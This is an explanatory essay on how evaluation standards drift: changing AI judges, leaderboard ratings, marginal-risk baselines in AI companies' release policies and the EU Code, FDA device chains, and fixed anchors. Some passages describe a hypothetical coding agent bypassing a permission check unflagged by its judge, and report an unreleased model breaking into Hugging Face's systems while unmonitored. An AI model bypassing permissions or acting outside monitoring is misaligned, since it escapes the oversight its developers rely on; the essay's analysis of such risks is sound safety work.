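The Llama judges improved steadily, but not all the others did. With a simple prompt, Gemini Flash matched the human grade exactly in 42.7 per cent of cases at version 2.5, 48.3 per cent at version 3.6 and 46.7 per cent at version 3.8. With the same prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact matches from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent. When the judges instead worked through a list of questions about each passage, the same replacement raised exact matches from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent, so a judge and its prompt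 need testing together.

Overall accuracy is a net figure, so it can rise even as the judge makes new mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7 per cent of the cases that the older version had graded correctly. If those cases were mostly of one kind, such as medical questions, the new judge would be less reliable on medical answers despite its higher overall accuracy. Comparing the two judges case by case would reveal the decline.

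Yang and colleagues found smaller effects. They made 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges and found a reliable difference in accuracy in only two, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed one. Most of the tests involved choosing between two answers, so the results are reassuring for developers who mainly use judges that way. Added leniency tends to cancel out in such a choice, so the results are weak evidence about judges that give absolute scores. Two equally accurate judges can also make different mistakes.

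### When the judge changes during monitoring

When a company uses an automated judge on a live product, the judge's provider may update it without anyone at the company knowing. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled items into the stream of new answers. Changes in the product can't affect the scores of these items, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

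Li tested the method on a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge was slightly more lenient on nearly every measure, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. An alarm that responds only to falling scores can't detect this, and the extra leniency could also hide a real decline in the product. With 200 fixed items, and one rescored for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one set of data and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed items, and one rescored for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each set.

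When the alarms for the product and the judge go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge. This is reasonable because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable, but the product may have declined too. To find out, the developer still has to score old and new answers with the same judge. Checking the judge for drift too often can also cause false alarms. In Li's simulations, a conventional test repeated after every new result raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs on the first set of data in which nothing had changed.

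### Judges trained on the work they grade

A judge can also change when its developer trains it on the output of the systems it grades. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that contribute to their own improvement, discusses this and calls a change in the criteria for judging updates "evaluator drift".

Suppose a coding agent finds a way around a permission check and finishes its tasks faster. The judge rewards finished tasks and doesn't flag the missing permission, so the developer accepts the update. If the developer then trains the next judge on accepted work, its examples of good work will include the shortcut, and it may be even less likely to flag the problem. That judge is probably the closest automated equivalent to Pauly's young scientists, because its standard comes from the recent state of the system it is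 supposed to check.

It is unclear how often this happens. Some training methods already use a model's own judgments to improve it, and researchers have documented many biases in AI judges. But Gong and colleagues describe reinforcing blind spots as a risk, and they list how to evaluate safety when the judge changes among the field's open problems.

A developer can check for a falling standard by giving successive judges the same saved set of proposed updates, including the ones that earlier judges rejected. If a newer judge accepts work that an older one rejected, the standard may have fallen, though the older judge may have been wrong. The set needs the rejected work because a more lenient judge would probably agree with nearly everything the older judge accepted.

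This comparison can't reveal a fault that every version of the judge shares. To detect one, Gong and colleagues suggest measuring the risk of each proposed update separately, with a fixed reference, then subtracting the average for all proposals from the average for those accepted. If one proposal acts harmfully in 10 per cent of tests and another in 30 per cent, the average is 20 per cent. A judge that always picks the riskier one produces a difference of 10 percentage points, even if its standard never changes. The reference must not share the judge's fault, which is hard to guarantee if both learned from similar data.

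### Ratings in a changing pool

Leaderboards often rate models by how they do against each other. A common method is the Elo system, which comes from chess and uses the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference between them matters, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction. The comparisons determine the models' order and the gaps between them, but whoever runs the leaderboard has to choose the overall level, for example by keeping the average rating at 1,500.

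Suppose a leaderboard contains a developer's four latest models, and each model wins only 48 per cent of its comparisons with the one before. The gap between successive models is then about 14 points, so the ratings from oldest to newest are 1,521, 1,507, 1,493 and 1,479. When the next model replaces the oldest, the ratings shift so that they average 1,500 again. The four ratings are the same as before, with the newest model again at 1,479.

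This decline could continue indefinitely. After 20 releases, the newest model would beat the original only about 17 per cent of the time. The leaderboard wouldn't show this, because the newest model would still beat the oldest one listed about 44 per cent of the time. If each model were slightly better than the last, the newest would always be rated 1,521, and the leaderboard wouldn't show the improvement either.

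The ratings of unchanged models reveal the decline. In this example, a model enters the pool at 1,479 and rises to 1,493, 1,507 and 1,521 before it leaves, although nobody has altered it. Its rating rises because the other models in the pool are getting worse, and would fall if they were improving.

A new judge could also move an unchanged model's rating, by favouring a different style of answer. To tell the two causes apart, the developer can check how often one unchanged model beats another on the same prompts. New models can't affect that win rate, so if it moves by more than chance explains, the judge has probably changed.

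## Baselines in the rules for releasing AI models

Some of the rules that companies use to decide whether a model is safe to release measure its risk relative to models that people can already use. The result therefore depends on those other models, just as a model's rating on a leaderboard depends on which other models are in the pool.

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is the amount that a new model adds to a baseline. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack in any one year is 1.8 per cent once a company has released its new model. Suppose also that the company knows what the chance would be in other circumstances, which no real company does:

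| Baseline | Chance of an attack | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 1.0% | 0.8 points |
| Only the AI models of 2023 | 1.1% | 0.7 points |
| All models up to the company's own previous one | 1.5% | 0.3 points |
| The same, plus a competitor's newer model | 1.7% | 0.1 points |

The new model appears eight times as risky against the first baseline as against the last, although the model and the world it enters are the same. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, discusses all four baselines and concentrates on the last.

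### Small steps and a large total

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks, and found that companies did not consistently specify which kind they used.

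They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If R₀ is the risk before AI and Rₙ is the risk after the nth release, then

marginal risk of release n = Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁

and the marginal risks of all the releases add up to Rₙ − R₀. Limiting each one doesn't limit the sum. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack starts at 1.0 per cent, every release adds 0.1 points, and all the companies accept anything up to 0.2 points. After ten releases the chance has doubled and nobody has broken the rule. With a pre-AI baseline, the third release would have exceeded the limit.

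The risk adds up as it does when a developer compares each version with the last, but here every company's releases move the baseline. If five competitors each release two models a year, a company that skips a year will find the baseline ten steps higher. It can release a model much more dangerous than its last and still report a marginal risk of 0.1 points.

A pre-AI baseline can also miss some risks. If each company tests only its own model against the technology of 2023, nobody counts the effect of people combining several models, or of more people using them. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

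Marginal risk can also be misleadingly small when several developers could each cause the same harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have developed the cancer even without exposure at that mine. Each mine's marginal risk is then zero, even though the mines together caused the cancer. Courts in some countries would hold every owner liable.

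The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes a similar point about a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. This wouldn't be acceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless. The post also estimates that, with three to ten leading AI developers, one developer's marginal risk should still be a third to a tenth of the total. A reply below the post disputes this with the example of three developers who are each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster.

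Both are right, for different levels of risk. If n developers each have an independent chance p of causing the disaster, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

marginal risk of one developer = p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The second formula is the chance that this developer causes the disaster and none of the others does. With three developers, the results are:

| Chance that each developer causes the disaster | Total risk | Marginal risk of one developer |
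|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.0 points |
| 30% | 65.7% | 14.7 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

If each of three developers independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about three times the marginal risk from any one of them, which matches the post's estimate. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the total is 31 times the marginal risk, because the disaster would probably happen whatever any one developer did. A rule that allowed every developer with a marginal risk below 5 percentage points would stop all three if each had a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but would let all three continue if each had an 80 per cent chance.

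### What marginal risk is good for

Companies still have good reason to use marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. Comparisons are easier, because researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, and see which gets further with a difficult laboratory task. This shows whether the model helps, though not how likely an attack is.

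A baseline also keeps a company from blaming its model for risks that already existed. A chatbot that repeats a school chemistry textbook adds very little risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a model does more than match existing tools.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for.

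This is a good argument about whether one company should stop alone, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable, and every other company can make it too. Anthropic accepts these limits, since it wants governments or other outside bodies to judge the safety of all the leading developers' systems. Until they do, marginal risk can help a company choose between its options, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a model is safe.

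### Comparing with a competitor

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

| Company | Comparison in its framework, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
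| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models with published weights |
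| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Most of these clauses were new or broader than before. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had none, and Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with governments. Meta's clause is the most vulnerable to the asbestos problem. Read literally, it would let two companies with equally dangerous models each conclude that its own model is not critical, because the threat would exist without it. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the clause in practice.

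To lower its safeguards without raising the total risk, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would make little difference to that risk. Judging how dangerous a model is can be hard even when the model is the company's own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI's monitoring was not running on it. OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

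Competitors also keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that doesn't account for these will underestimate how careful its rival is, and may lower its own safeguards for no good reason. Commercial pressure makes it more tempting to underestimate a rival's safeguards than to overestimate them.

Whether matching a competitor would leave the total risk unchanged depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say the total would stay the same only if criminals already know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a terrorist might use a famous model because he has never heard of the more dangerous one.

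The number of accidents a model causes depends on how many people use it. Suppose one company's chatbot has 100 million users and gives seriously harmful health advice to 2 in every million, while a smaller rival's has 10 million users and gives such advice to 10 in every million. Together they give harmful advice to 300 people. If the larger company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 1,100, even though its chatbot is still no worse than the rival's.

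The case for matching a competitor is weakest when the risk is loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts dangerously on its own. Two models that each have a 1 per cent chance of this carry almost twice the risk of one, even if they never interact.

Williams and colleagues describe a fast and a slow way for standards to fall. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid a disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In the "boiling frog" case, companies make many separate decisions that each add a little risk, and nobody notices the total. The slow decline seems harder to detect because it requires no single decision that anyone would object to. Both scenarios are predictions based on the companies' incentives, as the brief gives no example of a company using one of these clauses to lower its safeguards.

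Comparisons with others can also raise standards. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, named from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If regulators apply it properly, each improvement raises the standard for the next system, whereas a clause that lets a company follow its least careful rival lowers the standard.

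### Anthropic's current policy

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place in time. That was an absolute standard, although a clause on competitors had already weakened it.

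In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It replaces the old promise with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must give the absolute risk that remains from each type of threat after safeguards. The company also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is fairly small.

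Anthropic has further duties if it judges that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose risks anyway. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve a Risk Report themselves. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, must explicitly approve the report.

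These are useful protections against a shifting baseline, because every report must include the total even when the argument for release is relative. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. The policy also sets no level of absolute risk at which the company must stop regardless of what its competitors do.

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors in a way that could raise its own standards. If it has a clear lead in developing AI that can automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it promises to delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The second promise doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't make that case, though the company says it would strongly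 consider pausing in other cases too.

The thresholds themselves have firmer baselines. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asks whether the model would let a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A footnote defines "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline stays the same as models improve, unless Anthropic rewrites the footnote.

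For automated AI research, Anthropic had to choose whether to compare the pace of progress with the earlier pace or with what it would be without AI tools. If other sources of progress declined, progress could be no faster than before but still much faster than it would be without AI tools. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this would not cross its threshold, which requires progress at double the earlier rate. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement, whereas a steady pace may just continue. The choice is defensible for that purpose, but the threshold therefore doesn't measure how dependent AI research has become on AI.

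An absolute assessment can still rely on earlier models as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) is unlikely, partly because of experience with previous Anthropic models. This is reasonable evidence if the company assessed those models well. If it missed the same problem in all of them, their good record would make the new models look safer than they are, so it matters that Anthropic also relies on a direct assessment of the new models.

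### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses fixed baselines to assess how dangerous a model is and a moving one to help decide how to respond. A model reaches the High threshold for biological risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. One of the tests for the Critical level of self-improvement is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. These two baselines stay the same even if competitors release more dangerous models.

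Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold and the safeguards those companies are known to use. A separate clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards.

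Fortune (2025) reported that the clause meant OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. To use the clause, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

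The requirement to stay ahead of the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it sets no minimum level of safeguards. Suppose safeguards were scored, with OpenAI at 10 and a rival at 6. OpenAI could fall to 7, and if the rival later fell to 4, OpenAI could fall to 5. Each time, OpenAI would have to judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but the baseline for that judgment would already include the rival's latest release. The danger comes from companies that don't follow the rule, because two companies that both followed it would each have to stay above the other and so couldn't lower each other's safeguards. Public acknowledgement would at least leave a record of each reduction.

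Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, models that OpenAI compresses or fine-tunes from one that stayed below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it would measure that increase from the original model or from the latest derived one. If it used the latest, a series of small increases could escape notice, though the framework separately covers any update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

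OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in 2026. In May, in a separate document on EU and Californian rules, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way.

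Meanwhile, the old thresholds remained in use. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. The 2025 framework had anticipated an update before any model reached that threshold.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out a different aim, which was to have documentation approaching the standard of a safety case before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies produce. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Because a safety case has to address absolute risk, a comparison with rivals would be harder to use as the whole argument, though it could still be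 part of one.

### The European Code of Practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether signatories may measure safety risks relative to competitors. For security, the Code appears to allow a comparison with models whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model no better than one they could download.

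Appendix 2 of the Code's safety chapter contains a more general comparison. The appendix excuses a developer from some requirements, notably having independent outside evaluators test the model, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable existing one. Google DeepMind made much the same kind of argument about Gemini 3.6 Flash and the critical capability levels. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for the exemption on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

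The developer first needs a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the safety chapter came out, or have completed the full process of risk assessment and mitigation, with the developer finding the risk acceptable and sending its report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know enough about a model it built itself. Finally, the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risk unacceptable.

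The new model then has to match the reference. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks of dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference, for example in safeguards or behaviour, that could be expected to increase the risk. When information is incomplete, the developer has to allow a wide enough safety margin.

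These comparisons can form a chain only if a model excused as "similarly safe" can serve as the reference for the next one. The Code has no explicit rule on this. On the most natural reading, such a model can't be the reference, because it was excused from part of the process and so has not completed the full process. A developer could argue that its model completed everything the Code required of it after exemptions, but the word "full" would then add very little, so the stricter reading seems better.

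The difference between the two readings could be large. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 60 on a test of biological knowledge and the developer treats 2 points as a minor increase. On the strict reading, every later model has to stay within 2 points of 60 until one of them undergoes a full assessment. On the looser reading, each model could score 2 points more than the last, so the tenth could reach 80 without outside testing.

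Even on the strict reading, models from before the Code can serve as references without having completed its assessment, so the starting point may be less safe than it appears. This matters less as time passes, because a new model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 is unlikely to be among the most capable. But a developer could still use the provision for a long series of smaller models.

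The Code also lets developers disregard "minor increases" in capability that cause no material increase in risk. It gives no numerical definition of "minor", so developers have to judge what qualifies. With a fixed reference, these increases can't build up from model to model, although small increases in several abilities could matter more together. Developers can start again from a higher score after a full assessment, but only if that assessment finds the risk acceptable in its own right.

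If a reference model turns out to be unsafe and loses its status, the Code gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference for any model that relied on it, or to meet the requirements the developer had skipped.

### Chains of medical devices

The strict reading doesn't apply in US medical device law. The FDA clears most moderate-risk devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety.

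The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an earlier device, and so on. Many of these chains end with devices that were on sale before the modern law took effect in May 1976. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, pointed out in a 2011 report that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of those early devices. A new device could therefore be equivalent to its predicate without anyone having shown that either was safe. The EU Code's exception for older models creates a similar weakness, although it does not involve a long chain of comparisons.

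*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. These included metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had since abandoned. DePuy had not tested the ASR XL in a clinical trial before selling it. The company recalled the hip in 2010 after data from a British registry showed that about 13 per cent of patients needed another operation within five years.

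*Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan et al., 2017) traced 61 surgical mesh devices back to just two, which entered the market in 1985 and 1996. The manufacturer of the 1996 device, the ProteGen sling, recalled it in 1999. Randomised trials of the later devices appeared a median of five years after the FDA had cleared them. In 2016 the FDA began to require evidence of safety and effectiveness for each such mesh, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling them for prolapse repair through the vagina because they hadn't provided enough evidence.

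These cases show that a long chain can lead to a harmful product, but they don't show how often it does, because researchers studied both families for the trouble the devices had caused. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 71 per cent of the 113 devices in the most serious class of recalls from 2005 to 2009 had come through 510(k). Most devices on the market had also come through 510(k), so that figure alone doesn't show that they were more likely to be recalled. The studies also don't establish that the devices got steadily worse along the chain, as drugs do in biocreep. The hip may have failed because of one poor design, which a clinical trial might have revealed regardless of the hip's ancestry.

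Old predicates can also be a problem. The FDA reported in 2018 that nearly a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and it wanted manufacturers to compare their devices with newer ones. Comparing with the original version caused the same problem in the simulation of diagnostic software. Under 510(k), manufacturers choose the predicate, so they can pick whichever is easiest to match.

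The same system applies to medical AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) examined the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain, so the latest device might not do the same job as the earlier ones, even though each device was judged equivalent to its predicate. Only a few recalls might have involved the AI component, which is mildly reassuring, but most of the devices had been on the market for only a few years.

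## How fixed anchors reveal drift

A chain of comparisons can't hide a long decline if someone also keeps one point of comparison unchanged and tests every version against it. This fixed anchor can be an old model, a set of saved answers, a judge or a written standard. Each of them holds something different still:

| Anchor | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, run again beside the new one | The system used for comparison | The prompts, the judge, and the settings the old model runs with |
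| Saved prompts with an old model's saved answers | The task and the answers | The judge |
| Frozen judge | The standard applied to every answer | The prompts, and how well the standard suits newer answers |
| Written threshold or specification | Whatever the text states | Everything the text leaves out |

An old model is the most adaptable of these, because it can answer questions that nobody had thought of when its developer released it. If users start asking about tax law, the developer can give the old and new models the same tax questions and have the same reviewers judge the answers on the same day. But the developer has to keep the old model running with the same hidden instructions and the same limit on answer length, or the anchor will move too.

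Saved answers are less adaptable than frozen models but keep more of the comparison fixed. Chen and colleagues, who used frozen models to correct the votes on Chatbot Arena, call saved pairs of prompts and answers a stricter anchor because a frozen model still receives new prompts. If reviewers accepted a saved answer last year and reject it this year, neither the question nor the answer can explain the change. Using saved answers also avoids running the old model again.

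Researchers often save only the prompts and give them to every new version of a model. The questions stay the same, but someone has to judge new answers each time. This works well for questions with one right answer, and less well when a person has to decide how harmful an answer is.

A frozen judge can be an AI model with published weights, run with the same prompt and settings every time. It doesn't have to be a very good judge, because any constant bias cancels out of the comparison. However, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that the judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. For example, a judge that can't recognise a dangerous dose of a drug would give a model the same score before and after it started recommending one.

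Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and it was in experiments on two small models. Most of the noise came from the models, which answer differently each time, so extra questions would add more precision than a better judge. A null test shows how much apparent drift is only noise, but it can't reveal a problem that the judge misses in both sets.

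A written threshold or specification holds constant only what it states. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and asked for code only. An answer passed if an online checker could run it unedited and it solved the problem. The pass rate fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June.

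The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70 per cent of the June answers passed, compared with 52 per cent in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but anyone who read the original criterion as a measure of programming skill would have concluded that it had become much worse. A company whose software ran the answers automatically would still have seen more of them fail. The criterion required both correct code and correct format, so a single pass rate couldn't show which requirement the model had stopped meeting.

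### Correcting for a judge who has changed

Nobody can freeze a human reviewer, but a developer can measure how far reviewers have moved and subtract the difference. At the first release, reviewers score the system's answers and also a set of answers that the developer will keep as an anchor. At a later release, reviewers score the new system's answers and the same saved answers again. Then

corrected change = (new score now − old score then) − (anchor score now − anchor score then)

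The first bracket is the change the developer would otherwise have reported. The second is the change in scores for answers that stayed the same, so it must come from the reviewers.

Suppose reviewers accepted 86 per cent of the old version's answers last year and accept 82 per cent of the new version's answers this year. The system seems to have got 4 points worse. But over the same period, acceptance of the saved answers fell from 85 to 78 per cent:

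(82 − 86) − (78 − 85) = −4 + 7 = +3

The reviewers became 7 points stricter, and the system improved by 3 points. A developer who trusted the raw figures might have withdrawn the better version.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose acceptance stays at 80 per cent from one year to the next, while acceptance of the saved answers rises from 80 to 86 per cent:

(80 − 80) − (86 − 80) = 0 − 6 = −6

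The system has got 6 points worse, but the raw figures show no decline because reviewers have become more lenient.

The formula is simpler if the anchor consists of the old version's answers. In that case, the old score then and the anchor score then are the same number, so they cancel, leaving the new score now minus the anchor score now. This means today's reviewers judge both versions. A developer who replaces an automated judge without rescoring old answers doesn't have the anchor score now. A separate anchor is useful because the developer can choose which answers go into it and keep it the same through many releases.

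All of this assumes that the reviewers' standard has shifted by the same amount for the system as for the anchor. If it has shifted by s points for the system's answers and by a points for the anchor's, then

corrected change = true change + (s − a)

In the first case, the reviewers became 7 points stricter towards the anchor. If they became only 4 points stricter towards the system, that strictness explains its entire 4-point fall, and the apparent 3-point improvement is an error.

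The two shifts may differ because the anchor's acceptance rate has little room to rise. If reviewers already accept 99 per cent of the saved answers, acceptance can rise by only one percentage point, however lenient they become. The anchor therefore needs plenty of borderline answers, whose verdicts are the most likely to change when the standard does. The shifts may also differ because reviewers come to dislike an old-fashioned style of answer without becoming stricter about anything else. And some judges start to score weak work lower and strong work higher, as one version of the Gemma judge did with research proposals. A developer can check for this by keeping several anchors of different quality. If their scores all move by about the same amount, a single correction is reasonable. If they don't, the developer should compare each answer with anchors of similar quality, or fall back on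 side-by-side comparisons with the old model.

Correcting the scores also adds random error, because the result depends on four measurements instead of two. If each percentage in the first case came from 1,000 separate answers, the standard error would be about 1.6 points for the raw change and 2.4 for the corrected one. An improvement of 3 points could then easily be chance. With 10,000 answers in each group, the standard error of the corrected change would be about 0.8 points, and the improvement would be fairly convincing. (As with repeated prompts, scoring the same saved answers both times usually reduces the error.)

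### What school tests show about anchors

Exam boards have to separate changes in pupils from changes in the test. Admissions tests such as the American ACT and SAT use different questions at different sittings for security, and some versions turn out slightly harder than others. One way to make scores comparable is to repeat some of the same questions across versions.

Suppose last year's pupils scored 65 per cent on one version of a test and this year's scored 60 per cent on another. If both groups scored 70 per cent on the questions that appear in both versions, they were probably equally able, and the new version is 5 points harder. If this year's pupils instead scored 66 per cent on those shared questions, about 4 points of the fall come from the pupils and 1 from the test.

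Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* sets two conditions for this method. The common questions must represent the content of the whole test and appear in the same context each time. If a reading test's common questions were all about vocabulary, they would not show a decline in comprehension. Similarly, a developer who saved only questions about weapons could not use them to correct scores for medical advice.

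Essays need a different kind of anchor, because the examiners may change as well as the questions. An exam board can keep some of last year's essays, remove the marks, and mix the essays into this year's pile. If they averaged 14 out of 20 last year and 13 this year, the examiners have become about a point stricter. The examiners must not know which essays are old, since they might take special care over them or try to guess the original mark. Hiding which answers are old is harder with AI, because reviewers who use chatbots every day may recognise an old model's style.

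The importance of context became clear in the United States in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of schoolchildren since 1969 to track changes in their attainment. Its 1986 reading results seemed to show a substantial fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that NAEP had apparently never had such an abnormal result, and that its executive director called it "a real mystery".

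Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out that changes to the assessment had caused the fall, and they could not estimate the size of that effect from the existing data.

The US Education Department also appointed a panel of 15 experts, which found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). The panel thought such changes might have hurt weaker pupils most, because the gap between low and high scores had widened greatly. It also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high. Tougher graduation rules might have made more teenagers drop out, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds who remained.

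One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real, partly because schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to read by linking letters to sounds. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, thought that curricula couldn't change fast enough to explain such a large fall in two years.

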